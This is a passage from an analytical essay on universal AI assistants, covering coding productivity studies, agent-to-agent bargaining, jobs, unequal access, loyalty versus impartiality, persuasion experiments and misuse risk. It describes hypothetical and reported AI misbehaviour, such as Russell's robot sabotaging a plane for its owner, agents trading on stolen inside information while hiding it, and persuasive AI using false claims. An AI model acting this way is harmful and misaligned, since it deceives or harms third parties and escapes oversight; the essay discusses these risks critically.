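Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a "weak link" model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. How far output can grow depends on how easily the previous stage's output can replace human effort. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, and here the estimate is 0.25, which is very low. In a simple example where code C and human effort H both start at 1 and have equal weight, output is (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3). With human effort unchanged, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

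Even the 30% rise in releases may overstate the benefit to the public. Demirer and colleagues also examined four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had grown in most of them, but total use of new apps during their first three months had not increased in any. A larger share of new apps had hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where some of the benefit may lie.

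*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company where the chief technology officer had told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. Output was measured in pull requests merged into the main program. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44 a month, up from 21. Some of that rise had other causes, and the researchers cautiously estimate that AI increased output by about 46%. The typical pull request also got longer, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

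Checking all this code doubled each reviewer's load. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered 84%. The company had got past its bottleneck partly by having people check a smaller share of the code. Developers reversed more changes than before, but reversals grew more slowly than the total number of changes. That is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects, as well as code that will be hard to maintain.

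The survey and interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) don't support the idea that AI review solves the problem of too much AI-written code. Developers often have to spend time checking whether the automated reviewer's comments are valid. Demirer's team nevertheless expects better AI to ease the bottlenecks, according to MIT Sloan. If they are right, the estimate of 0.25 describes only one stage in the technology's development and shouldn't be used to forecast the 2030s.

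### When assistants bargain with each other

An assistant that buys and sells for its user can do well at another user's expense. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude trade their belongings for them over a week in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell and buy, and each had $100 to spend. The agents then posted advertisements, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and one bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

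The company was secretly running three other versions of the market. In two of them, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, its most capable model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and, as a buyer, paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38. Instructions to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference.

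The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants scored the two models' deals 4.05 and 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. The trial was small, and its participants were employees of one company who traded with each other for small sums and had no reason to cheat. A car dealer would have a stronger motive to exploit a buyer's weaker agent.

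*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier simulation with larger purchases and more kinds of model. Nine models bargained over real products, from electronics to houses, at realistic prices but without real buyers. Stronger models got better terms, and the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model shifted the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the weakest model was selling, while changing the seller's model shifted it by 14.9 points when the weakest model was buying. If that pattern holds, a shop gains more from having an excellent agent than its customers gain from getting one too.

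Some agents also made mistakes that few people would. They spent more than their user's budget, paid more than the shop price or sold goods for less than they had cost. Buying agents with large budgets settled sooner, though they had been told to get the lowest price. These models are old now and their successors probably make fewer such errors, but that won't remove the advantage of having the better agent.

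Agents can do more than haggle over prices, though. Most of the employees in Anthropic's market said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for the service, presumably because it found buyers for things they would never have bothered to advertise. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* in a personal capacity, sees much larger benefits of this kind. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if bargaining were cheap and easy, a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal that left both better off. Usually they don't, because it costs too much to find everyone affected, agree terms and enforce them. Governments make a general rule instead, or people put up with the pollution.

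An agent could do this bargaining in the background. In one of Krier's examples, a family whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel lorries to enter its street. A delivery firm's agent compares that price with the cost of another route. The neighbours' agents waive the charge for a woman in labour on her way to hospital. In another example, agents for 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a price for accepting more pollution from a factory. Obadia's (2026) programme for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency also starts from the premise that AI is sharply reducing the costs of making and enforcing agreements.

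A resident might demand a fortune to agree. To discourage this, Krier proposes that neighbours pool their agents. Each person would privately state the least they would accept, and the software would make a single offer. Anyone who exaggerates risks losing the deal and their share of the money. That would restrain many people, but an owner whose figure affects the final price could still gain by overstating it a little. Krier adds a fee that rises with the price a person claims, which would help more.

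Making bargaining easier also doesn't settle who has to pay whom. If lorry operators have a right to use the street, the family must pay them to stay away, and a poor family may not be able to. Krier accepts that some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, should be decided by equal votes rather than bids. He also acknowledges an objection associated with the economist Daron Acemoglu, that powerful people can't credibly promise not to use their power after making a deal. Somebody therefore has to settle rights and be able to enforce promises before the agents start bargaining.

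In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect agents to greatly reduce the cost of search and contracts, but also to congest markets and make prices harder to compare. Each person may have good reason to adopt an agent even if everyone ends up worse off. This had already happened on a small scale to applicants on Freelancer.com. So Krier's argument is strongest where no one bargains now, as on the asthmatic child's street, and weaker where people already bargain and better agents would mostly change who wins.

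### Is there a third sector?

For most people, the largest question about universal assistants is whether they will still have a job. At a summit in November 2026, Russell called it "sort of a fallacy to say, oh, there'll always be new jobs", Hindustan Times reports in *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*. Machines have already taken over much physical work, and people have moved into work that needs thought. Once machines can do both, he said, it isn't clear that there is a "third sector" in which people can produce anything of economic value. The new jobs would go to machines as well. Mint, reporting the same conversation, quotes him conceding that there have always been new jobs before.

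Economists who are less worried give two main replies. One is that automation takes over tasks rather than whole occupations, and makes the remaining tasks more valuable. This is the weak-link argument applied to workers. If software is scarce because people have to check it, those who can check it should be able to charge more. New tasks also appear, such as supervising coding agents. The other reply is that some services are worth more because a person provides them. Parents may want a person to look after their toddler however good the robot is, and Russell himself has said that he values a listener who actually cares.

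The weak-link reply assumes that people will still do at least one of the necessary tasks. This is reasonable for a human-level assistant that is competent at most tasks, since the remaining tasks can hold back everything else. The reply fails for AGI in Russell's sense, which would leave no tasks over. Russell and his critics are therefore often talking about different machines. His argument also requires capable robots, because software alone can't do physical work such as mending a roof.

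Even with AGI, people would still want human company and care, and would pay for some things because a person did them, so Russell's claim is too strong here. But it is much harder to show that such work could support most of the population at a decent wage. Customers need an income before they can hire nannies and musicians. If most income goes to the owners of machines, the number of these jobs will depend on what those owners want to buy, or on how much governments tax them.

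The programming studies contain evidence for both sides. At He's company, total pull requests tripled while output per active developer doubled, so about 50% more people were submitting code. Some were managers who had previously written little code, so the increase doesn't measure new jobs, but one wouldn't expect it from a firm replacing its programmers. The number of people reviewing code also grew by half. However, machines overtook humans at reviewing within months of the company's announcement, and a weak-link economist might have advised a worried programmer to move into that task.

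Young workers may be among the first to lose out, because firms usually give beginners routine work that an assistant can do, and it is easier not to hire someone than to dismiss them. If Russell is right, this will happen first in jobs done on a computer. In its report on his talk, Mint says that firms in finance, retail, customer support and other industries have already laid people off to become leaner through AI. That is weak evidence on its own, because a company that hired too many people has an incentive to blame AI for the layoffs.

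Even a clear fall in junior hiring could have several causes. Assistants might be doing the work. Employers might still want beginners but have lost one way to tell the good ones from the rest, and so prefer people with a record, as they did on Freelancer.com. Firms whose staff work from home may also find beginners harder to train, or realise they can hire experienced people in cheaper countries. It is hard to separate these causes using occupational statistics, because the jobs most exposed to AI are mostly ones people can do from home.

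A convincing study would compare jobs that are equally easy to do remotely but differ in how much of the work AI can do. It would also check whether the fall in junior hiring began before chatbots spread in late 2022, since remote work expanded two years earlier. The right remedy depends on the cause, since paid trial periods would help good beginners whom employers can't identify, but would do little for those whose work no longer needs a person. Even if AI caused the whole fall, that wouldn't establish Russell's long-term claim, because workers who lost one kind of job have often found another later.

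None of the studies of programmers gives an obvious productivity reason to stop hiring juniors. At the company in He's study, adopting AI raised output by about 27% for the lowest grade of engineers and about 42% for senior engineers, but the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. A firm that hires only seniors must also consider who will replace them, since people who never do beginners' work may never learn to check it.

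### Who has a good one

A basic assistant is free to anyone with a phone and a connection, but that still excludes people without reliable electricity. Among people who are connected, the more important difference will probably be in how good their assistants are and how much they can use them. In 2023, access to GPT-4 cost $20 a month, according to Cui and colleagues. By April 2026, He's company was spending an average of $856 a month on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for each developer who submitted work. Few households could pay that. Most people don't need such heavy professional use, but the spending shows how far the best-equipped users can get ahead of someone on a free plan.

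Whether assistants widen or narrow gaps seems to depend on what the user still has to do. The letter-writing button did nearly the whole job, and weak writers improved most. In the World Bank's trial in Benin City, students had to learn something themselves, and the stronger and better-off ones gained more. Early adopters at He's company had likewise been far more productive than their colleagues before using any AI. This pattern is plausible, because an assistant that replaces a skill helps people who lack it, while directing an assistant well requires knowing what to ask for. But the evidence comes from only a few cases.

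This offers some hope for equality as assistants improve and need less direction. But in bargaining, a person with a better agent than the other side's can win a little money from every sale, rental or contract, and spend some of it on an even better agent. Zhu's team warns that this could reinforce economic disparities. A percentage that comes to only a few dollars on a second-hand bicycle would matter on a house or a salary.

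A government could respond by giving every citizen or pupil an assistant. The modest Benin City programme suggests that such a scheme should budget for teachers, computers and electricity as well as software. Handing out accounts alone would be cheaper, but it would leave out the teachers' part. The scheme would also need to record poorer students' results separately, because the average can rise while the gap between poorer and richer students widens.

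A free basic assistant may not be enough for bargaining, because the outcome depends on how it compares with the other side's agent. Regulating the market might work better than giving people assistants. In two of Anthropic's four markets everybody had the same model, so nobody lost money through having the weaker one. A platform for renting flats could likewise provide landlords and tenants with equally capable agents, though it would have to stop landlords from using stronger ones of their own.

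Public buyers would also have to test what they are buying. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about how well agents perform, and note that suppliers will try to game the tests. Complaints probably won't provide that information, since Anthropic's employees couldn't tell when they had the worse model, even though they had every reason to be curious about the models.

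## Whose interests each assistant should serve

Each agent in Anthropic's office market worked for one employee, and the most it could cost anyone else was a few dollars on something like a bicycle. An assistant with access to its owner's accounts, messages and calendar could do other people much more harm. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) considers an assistant that attends only to what its owner wants and one that gives everybody's wishes equal weight, and he concludes that neither of these simple designs would work as it stands.

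### Harriet and her robot

Russell imagines a woman named Harriet who has forgotten her anniversary dinner at seven and has a meeting with the secretary-general at half past. Her robot, Robbie, tells her not to worry, because it has arranged a computer malfunction to delay the secretary-general's plane. If Harriet cared about other people, a robot that served her preferences would never do this, because she wouldn't want it to. But if she is indifferent to them, a loyal robot has no reason to avoid delaying planes or interfering with strangers' bank accounts.

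One remedy is to hold Harriet legally responsible for whatever Robbie does, as many American states do with the owners of dogs that bite. Russell replies that this gives a loyal machine a reason to avoid detection, but not to avoid the harm. Robbie could also behave badly without breaking the law, for example by cutting in line at the supermarket or walking past someone having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream doesn't melt. People mostly leave such loopholes alone because they understand the moral point of the rules or aren't clever enough to find the gaps, but neither would restrain a capable assistant with an indifferent owner.

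Russell recently told ERR that people who want a profit could prompt agents to steal inside information and trade on it. So far agents have been naive about such theft, but he thinks they will eventually be able to conceal it.

The impartial design also fails, because nobody would buy it. Harriet comes home hungry after a long day and asks her robot, Robbie, for dinner. Robbie answers that people in Somalia need help more urgently, tells her to cook for herself and leaves. Robbie is right by its own standard, but if nobody bought such robots, nobody would build them, and the people in Somalia would get no help either. Russell therefore thinks that Robbie needs some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid, and that society may have to compensate her when it wants the robot to help others. But if loyalty depended on price, the richest owners would have the assistants most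 willing to harm other people for their sake.

### Six people with loyal assistants

A small example shows how much loyalty is too much. Suppose an action gives an assistant's owner a gain of 10 and causes a loss of 3 to each of five other people, in some common unit. A loyal assistant counts only the owner's gain, so it acts. Another assistant gives other people's losses a weight *w*, where 0 means ignoring them and 1 means counting them as fully as the owner's. It acts only if the weighted loss, 5 × 3 × *w*, is less than 10, which means *w* is below two thirds.

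If all six people have loyal assistants, each person gains 10 from their own and loses 3 to each of the other five, for a net loss of 5. Everyone is worse off than if no assistant had acted. Anyone who switches to a more considerate assistant does even worse, because they give up the 10 and still lose the 15. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Competition between companies won't solve the problem, because a customer who wishes loyal assistants didn't exist can still have a good reason to choose one. Solving it would take a rule that binds all the assistants.

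Giving other people's interests half the weight of the owner's isn't enough here. The assistant compares the owner's gain of 10 with a weighted harm of 7.5 and acts, and if all six assistants work this way, everybody still loses 5. But the weight, *w*, doesn't have to reach 1. An assistant acts when the total harm to others is less than the owner's gain divided by *w*, so at a weight of 0.9 the harm can exceed the gain by at most about 11%. Harriet's assistant could therefore favour her slightly without doing much damage.

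That partly answers an objection from the economist Robin Hanson. In his review *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), he argues that giving Harriet's interests any extra weight could still lead Robbie to steal for her. It could, but only if the theft helped her almost as much as it hurt the victims. Hanson's better objection is that Russell seems to imagine that only Harriet has an advanced robot. If nearly everyone had one, he argues, the other robots would watch for cheating and work together to discourage it, and clever robot servants would cause no more trouble than clever human ones.

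In the example, the five neighbours could deter Harriet's assistant if it expected the action to bring her more than 10 in penalties. This might work well for theft, and assistants could even make it worthwhile to pursue small losses that people now ignore. But a penalty requires a broken rule, and pushing in at the checkout breaks no law. The neighbours' assistants would also have to detect what Harriet's assistant had done, and Russell expects agents to get better at concealment. Hanson may be right that detection will keep pace, but neither he nor Russell has evidence from a society full of such machines.

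### Adding up wishes

The example assumes that one person's 10 and another's 3 are in the same unit. Economists use "utility" for a number that represents how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another, and they have long disagreed about whether anyone can compare utilities between people.

The economist John Harsanyi argued for adding up people's utilities. Suppose that someone acting for a population is indifferent between two outcomes whenever every member is. Together with standard assumptions about rational choice, this implies that that person must maximise a weighted sum of the members' utilities, *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ and so on. Harsanyi argued separately that an impartial agent should make the weights equal.

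Russell points out that the proof also assumes that everyone has the same beliefs about what will happen. If they don't, the weights have to shift over time towards the people whose predictions come true. He imagines a robot looking after two children, Alice, who is sure it will rain and wants to see a film, and Bob, who is sure it will be sunny and wants to go to the beach. Both happily accept a plan to see the film if it rains and go to the beach if it doesn't, because each expects to get the outing they want. Once the weather is known, the plan serves only the child who predicted it correctly.

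An assistant can't use Harsanyi's theorem to work out how much each person gains or loses. If the five neighbours really lose 2 each, not 3, their total loss of 10 equals the owner's gain, so a modest exaggeration is enough to turn an impartial assistant against her. Russell is fairly optimistic about this problem because he thinks that people's scales differ, but not usually by very large factors, and that machines could start with broad assumptions and refine them by watching what people do. Time might serve as a common unit, for instance by comparing a given pain with five more minutes in an airport departure lounge. That would help with large differences, such as a broken leg against a missed television programme, but it won't settle close cases, because five minutes matters far more to someone about to miss the last train.

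People also care about one another, so adding up their happiness can favour those who care less about others. Let *a* be Alice's own well-being and *b* Bob's. In Russell's model, Alice's overall happiness is *a* plus some caring factor times *b*, and Bob's is *b* plus his caring factor times *a*. Suppose Bob's factor is 0.5 and Alice, who is selfish, has a factor of 0. Their combined happiness is then 1.5*a* + *b*, so a robot that maximises it will favour Alice because Bob cares about her and she doesn't care about him. Russell notes that Bob would be content with this, and that it looks natural if Alice is his newborn daughter. It would look more like exploitation if they were colleagues.

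If Alice enjoys Bob's misfortunes, her factor is negative. At −0.5, his well-being counts for half as much as it would if she were indifferent to him. Below −1, the robot would hurt him to please her. Harsanyi proposed leaving sadism, envy, resentment and malice out of the sum, because goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt someone else.

Russell broadly agrees about sadism but hesitates over envy and pride. These are very common, and they work in much the same way mathematically, because an envious person gains when the other loses. The economist Jeffrey Sachs told him of a Bangladeshi farmer who had lost his house, his animals and a child in a flood, but who said he was happy because his neighbour had lost more. Russell worries that people may need some pride for their self-respect, and that a robot would struggle to distinguish someone who cares a little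 about a neighbour from someone who cares a lot but is also envious. An assistant that ignored all resentment would also ignore some injustice, because a tenant who resents a landlord may be envious or may have a legitimate complaint about the rent.

### Wishes that the assistant can change

A machine that has to satisfy people's preferences can also succeed by making those preferences easier to satisfy. Russell's example is the software that selects what people see on social media. It is designed to get clicks, and it can predict them better if its users become more predictable, which in his view often means more extreme. He holds such software partly responsible for the resurgence of fascism. His claim is hard to demonstrate, but the mechanism he describes doesn't require malice or much intelligence.

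We can't forbid assistants to change what people want, because any useful assistant gives its user new experiences, and experiences change people. Russell suggests that machines should instead learn which ways of being changed each person finds acceptable. For example, someone might welcome whatever views they gain from travel or serious debate, but object to the same views if a machine had quietly cultivated them.

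The same person may still want different things at different times. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he later begged for release. Patients' wishes about treatment at the end of life often change dramatically once they are seriously ill, and Russell doesn't claim to know whether their earlier or later wishes should prevail. An assistant that always obeys the latest instruction favors the later wishes. Relying on the user's approval creates a different problem, because Claude's users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them.

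### The company in the middle

Harriet and her neighbours are not the only people with an interest in what Robbie does. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describe a relationship between four parties: the user, the assistant, its developer and society. In their account, an assistant goes wrong if it disproportionately favours one party over another in any of these ways:

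| Favoured party | At whose expense | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | The assistant manipulates the user to further its own goals |
| Assistant | Society | Its manipulation of the user spreads misinformation |
| User | Society | The assistant helps the user dominate other people |
| Developer | User | The assistant manipulates the user to further the company's goals |
| Developer | Society | The company benefits while its product undermines valuable institutions |
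| Society | User | The assistant restricts the user too much in the name of national security |

The assistant appears in this table because software may pursue goals that nobody wants, not because Gabriel and colleagues think it has interests that count morally. They also see nothing necessarily wrong with favouring the user over the developer, for example through strong privacy protections that keep valuable data from the company.

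A lot depends on what "disproportionately" means. Besides a weight like *w*, Gabriel and colleagues consider John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that people should be free to do as they wish unless they harm others. They also treat some claims, such as privacy, as rights that an assistant must respect even when its user would gain from violating them.

Whoever gets a job disappoints the other applicants, so an assistant that gave full weight to all their disappointment would hardly ever apply for anything. The six-person example hides this problem, and rights solve it. The other applicants have no right to the job, so the assistant may compete for it as hard as it can, but it may not sabotage their applications, because that would violate their rights. An assistant that respects rights can therefore side firmly with its user without cheating, and it needs far fewer guesses about how much each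 person minds. Weights are still useful for harms that violate no right, such as jumping a queue.

The companies that make assistants have settled on something similar. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, lists three goals: to empower users and developers, to prevent serious harm to users or others, and to protect OpenAI's licence to operate. (Developers are the businesses that build products on OpenAI's models. Anthropic calls them operators.) *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, not one it wants models to pursue autonomously. Models should follow a chain of command made up of the *Model Spec* and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This chain of command rules out the robot that leaves for Somalia, and the goal of preventing serious harm rules out the one that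 delays planes.

Anthropic's researchers proposed in 2021 that assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and colleagues think this standard has worked well for chatbots, but object that it doesn't explain what to do when helping one person would harm another. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 gives more guidance on such conflicts. It allows operators to restrict what Claude does for users, but not to turn Claude against them. It also says that Claude should take special care not to cause harm itself, but should be much more hesitant about intervening to prevent harms it hasn't been asked to address.

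Neither company has chosen pure loyalty or strict impartiality. Their position differs from Harriet's because the company writes the rules and has interests of its own. OpenAI's third goal includes protecting the company from legal and reputational harm. This is normal for a business, but a refusal that spares OpenAI a lawsuit may leave a user without a useful answer about a medicine or a lease.

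Outsiders also can't tell from a published document how a company uses its models in private. OpenAI says that the public version of its Model Spec may leave out details but is fully consistent with its intentions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier version, warns that good public principles are "cold comfort" if a separate specification tells internal models to act in OpenAI's interest.

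Advertising can set the developer's interests against the user's. Suppose someone asks for cheap running shoes that suit bad knees, and one manufacturer pays the assistant's developer for each sale. A search page would show the advertisement beside competing products, but an assistant can present it as personal advice. The assistant may also already know about the user's knees and income, and how easily the user gives in. The employees in Anthropic's market didn't notice when they had the weaker agent, so users probably wouldn't notice a slight bias towards one brand. A subscription would remove the advertiser, but the company would still have a reason to keep people subscribed. Gabriel and colleagues warn that commercial motives may lead developers to build assistants that keep people engaged or dependent, or that extract information for other purposes.

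### How persuasive an assistant can be

This matters more because assistants are very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

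The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation. They moved people 8.3 points more than the control conversation did, and AI moved people another 4.6 points. Many of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but the AI was still more persuasive.

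The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote nearly 300 words per message, almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. False claims seemed to persuade about as well as true ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell which persuaders were making things up.

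In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers, from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity, increased the average gift by about 7p. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21p.

These effects had mostly faded among participants whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them, so the study shows what a company could achieve with that instruction rather than how ordinary assistants behave. But people consult an assistant every day, and the experiments don't show how much the effects of repeated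 persuasion would add up.

Hackenburg and colleagues also see possible benefits, since small charities could afford excellent advocates and voters might be better informed. But they point out that even when both sides of a dispute have the same AI, its developer can still decide which positions it will argue for, so the contest isn't neutral. Universal access therefore doesn't reduce this power, and it gives the developer a larger audience.

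### A monitor in the user's pocket

Anyone who values personal freedom has reason to distrust an assistant that weighs society's interests against its user's. The assistant has access to the user's messages and to information about what they buy and fear. If it also has a duty to society, whoever defines that duty can use it to monitor every user. A government that regards criticism as a threat to public order could require assistants to refuse to draft critical leaflets and to report the people who ask for them. People are also entitled to some helpers who take their side. A defence lawyer doesn't balance the client's acquittal against the public's interest in a conviction, and clients who thought otherwise would not confide in their lawyers.

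The best reply is that an assistant can refuse to do harm without watching its user. Robbie can refuse to delay the plane without telling the airport that Harriet wanted it delayed. A human secretary can refuse to forge a signature without spying on her employer, and even a partisan defence lawyer may not bribe a juror. On this view, other people's interests limit only what the assistant itself does. It doesn't search its owner's files for wrongdoing, report what it happens to find or act against her on its own initiative. OpenAI's decision not to have models pursue humanity's benefit autonomously fits this view, and so does Anthropic's reluctance to have Claude intervene uninvited. Pure loyalty may require more surveillance, since in Hanson's version everyone else's assistants have to watch Harriet's assistant.

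This reply is a better answer to the charge of spying than to the charge of control. Once people do most of their work and correspondence through assistants, a refusal can be as effective as a ban. If the few companies that make good assistants all decided that their assistants wouldn't help organise a strike, workers would lose something important without any legislature voting on it. The limits should therefore be few and public, and users need some way to challenge them besides appealing to the company that wrote them. Catastrophic misuse is the hardest case for an assistant that refuses but never reports, because someone who is refused help with a biological weapon can ask another assistant.

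## Who should get which abilities, and on what terms

Nearly everyone who asks an assistant about viruses has a legitimate reason, but universal access also includes the few people who want to start an epidemic. An assistant that helps ordinary people do expert work will help them too. Some of them have presumably failed in the past, or never tried, because they lacked the skill. This misuse argument lies behind Russell's warning to ERR about arming billions of people with open-weight models. The comparison to arming people holds even if almost all of them are harmless, because a tiny fraction of billions can still be thousands.

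An assistant also increases how much one person can do. Russell told the World Economic Forum in 2023 that someone could have a language model read everything a person had posted online and then write an article to weaken that person's support for Ukraine. He said the user could do this for "a million people before lunch", and that it would be worth doing even if it worked on only a tenth of them.

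### Glass, metal and a battery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the general argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) with an imaginary history. Suppose that when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it had turned out that anyone could set one off with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could ban nuclear physics and confiscate glass and batteries, but students would work out what the ban was hiding, and some people would hide their materials. Nihilists, extortionists and curious people would destroy many cities. Bostrom thinks we were lucky that a real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

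Bostrom assumes only that the police can't watch everyone and that a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still let these people threaten everybody. He doesn't claim that anyone will invent something as bad as his imaginary bomb, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that nobody will.

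One of his suggestions for biology applies almost directly to assistants. A country could have a few closely monitored companies make DNA as a service, instead of letting anybody buy a machine that makes it to order. Researchers would still get their DNA. Running an assistant on a company's computers is like offering the service, and releasing its weights openly is like selling the machine.

### A calculation with invented numbers

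A rough calculation shows how the argument applies to a popular assistant. The number of users is meant to be realistic, but the other inputs are inventions. Suppose an assistant has 1.2 billion users, and one in a million of them, or 1,200 people, wants to cause mass harm. Without help, each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding in any year. With the assistant's full help, the chance is 1 in 1,000. Safeguards stop a share *s* of the 1,200 from getting that help, which leaves those people with their original chance. The expected number of attacks a year is then:

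1,200 × [(1 − *s*) × 1/1,000 + *s* × 1/100,000]

| Situation | Expected attacks a year | Roughly one every |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets help | 0.012 | 83 years |
| All 1,200 get help | 1.2 | 10 months |
| Safeguards stop 99% of them | 0.024 | 42 years |
| Safeguards stop 90% of them | 0.13 | 8 years |
| Safeguards stop 99%, but half of those refused get equal help elsewhere | 0.61 | 20 months |

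Even safeguards that stop 99% leave the danger at twice its original level, and attacks are more than five times as frequent at 90% as at 99%. The last row matters most for policy, because one company's excellent safeguards achieve little if the people it refuses can get equally good help from another model.

Safeguards also stop people who mean no harm. If the same filter refused one honest user in a thousand, it would turn away 1.2 million of them, about a thousand for every dangerous person it stopped. A refusal would therefore be very weak evidence that a user is dangerous. This is a practical reason for an assistant to refuse without reporting its user, and for companies to restrict as few subjects as they can.

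The example shows how the inputs combine, but it isn't a forecast, because nobody knows most of them. People who want to commit mass murder but never try don't appear in police records, and there have been far too few attempts to estimate a chance as small as 1 in 100,000. Developers can measure how often their safeguards stop hired testers, but a determined attacker may be more patient. If one user in 100 million were dangerous instead of one in a million, the expected number of attacks with full help would fall from 1.2 a year to 0.012, the same as the original figure for no help. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, warns against seemingly precise claims like these and recommends examining the actual pathways to disaster.

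### Novices in a laboratory

An experiment can partly test one of these inputs, the jump from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent eight weeks in a laboratory. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The instructions stated only the goal, so they had to find a method and choose the materials themselves.

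The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, along with the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests, so the trial tested how much the models could help, not how well the safeguards worked.

Four people with the models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three central tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the models seemed to help people get further. About 69% of those with the models kept human cells growing, against 55% of the others, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The group with the models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that a model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed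 at a typical task of this kind, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

In the invented example, a factor of 1.4 would raise the expected number of attacks from 0.012 a year to 0.017, and a factor of 2.62 would raise it to 0.031. Both factors are far below the example's hundredfold increase.

The trial still can't rule out a larger effect in a real attack. So few people finished that it would have missed a doubling of the odds about two times in three. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. They also worked alone, whereas a real group might include a trained biologist who could tell good advice from bad. Hong and colleagues say that the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

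Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which suggests that the models helped so little partly because people learn some laboratory skills best by watching. As with the programmers on GitHub, help with most stages achieves little if a person must still do one stage by hand. But a later analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, listed by Homeland Security News Wire, found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. Better models could remove that obstacle, so the reassuring 2025 result may not hold for them.

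A company that runs its own model can notice possibly dangerous use and act on it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The company banned and reported the accounts. "Could support" may also describe legitimate research, so we can't tell from the disclosure how many of these users meant harm.

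### What criminals already use

The evidence on computer crime is more direct, because criminals already use AI for it. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes criminals who prepared a mass attack using a previously unknown software flaw, which AI probably helped them exploit. It also mentions a scam network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT for romance and investment fraud until OpenAI disrupted it.

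Most of the documented cases involve closed models, which run only on their developers' or partners' computers. This weakens an argument in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* by Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026). He points out that a company can cut off only its own customers, and says the people its critics fear were never customers, but some of them plainly were. The record is also biased, however, because companies can see and report misuse of closed models, while nobody may notice what a criminal does with a downloaded one. The security firm CrowdStrike did find that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

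### The case for wide distribution

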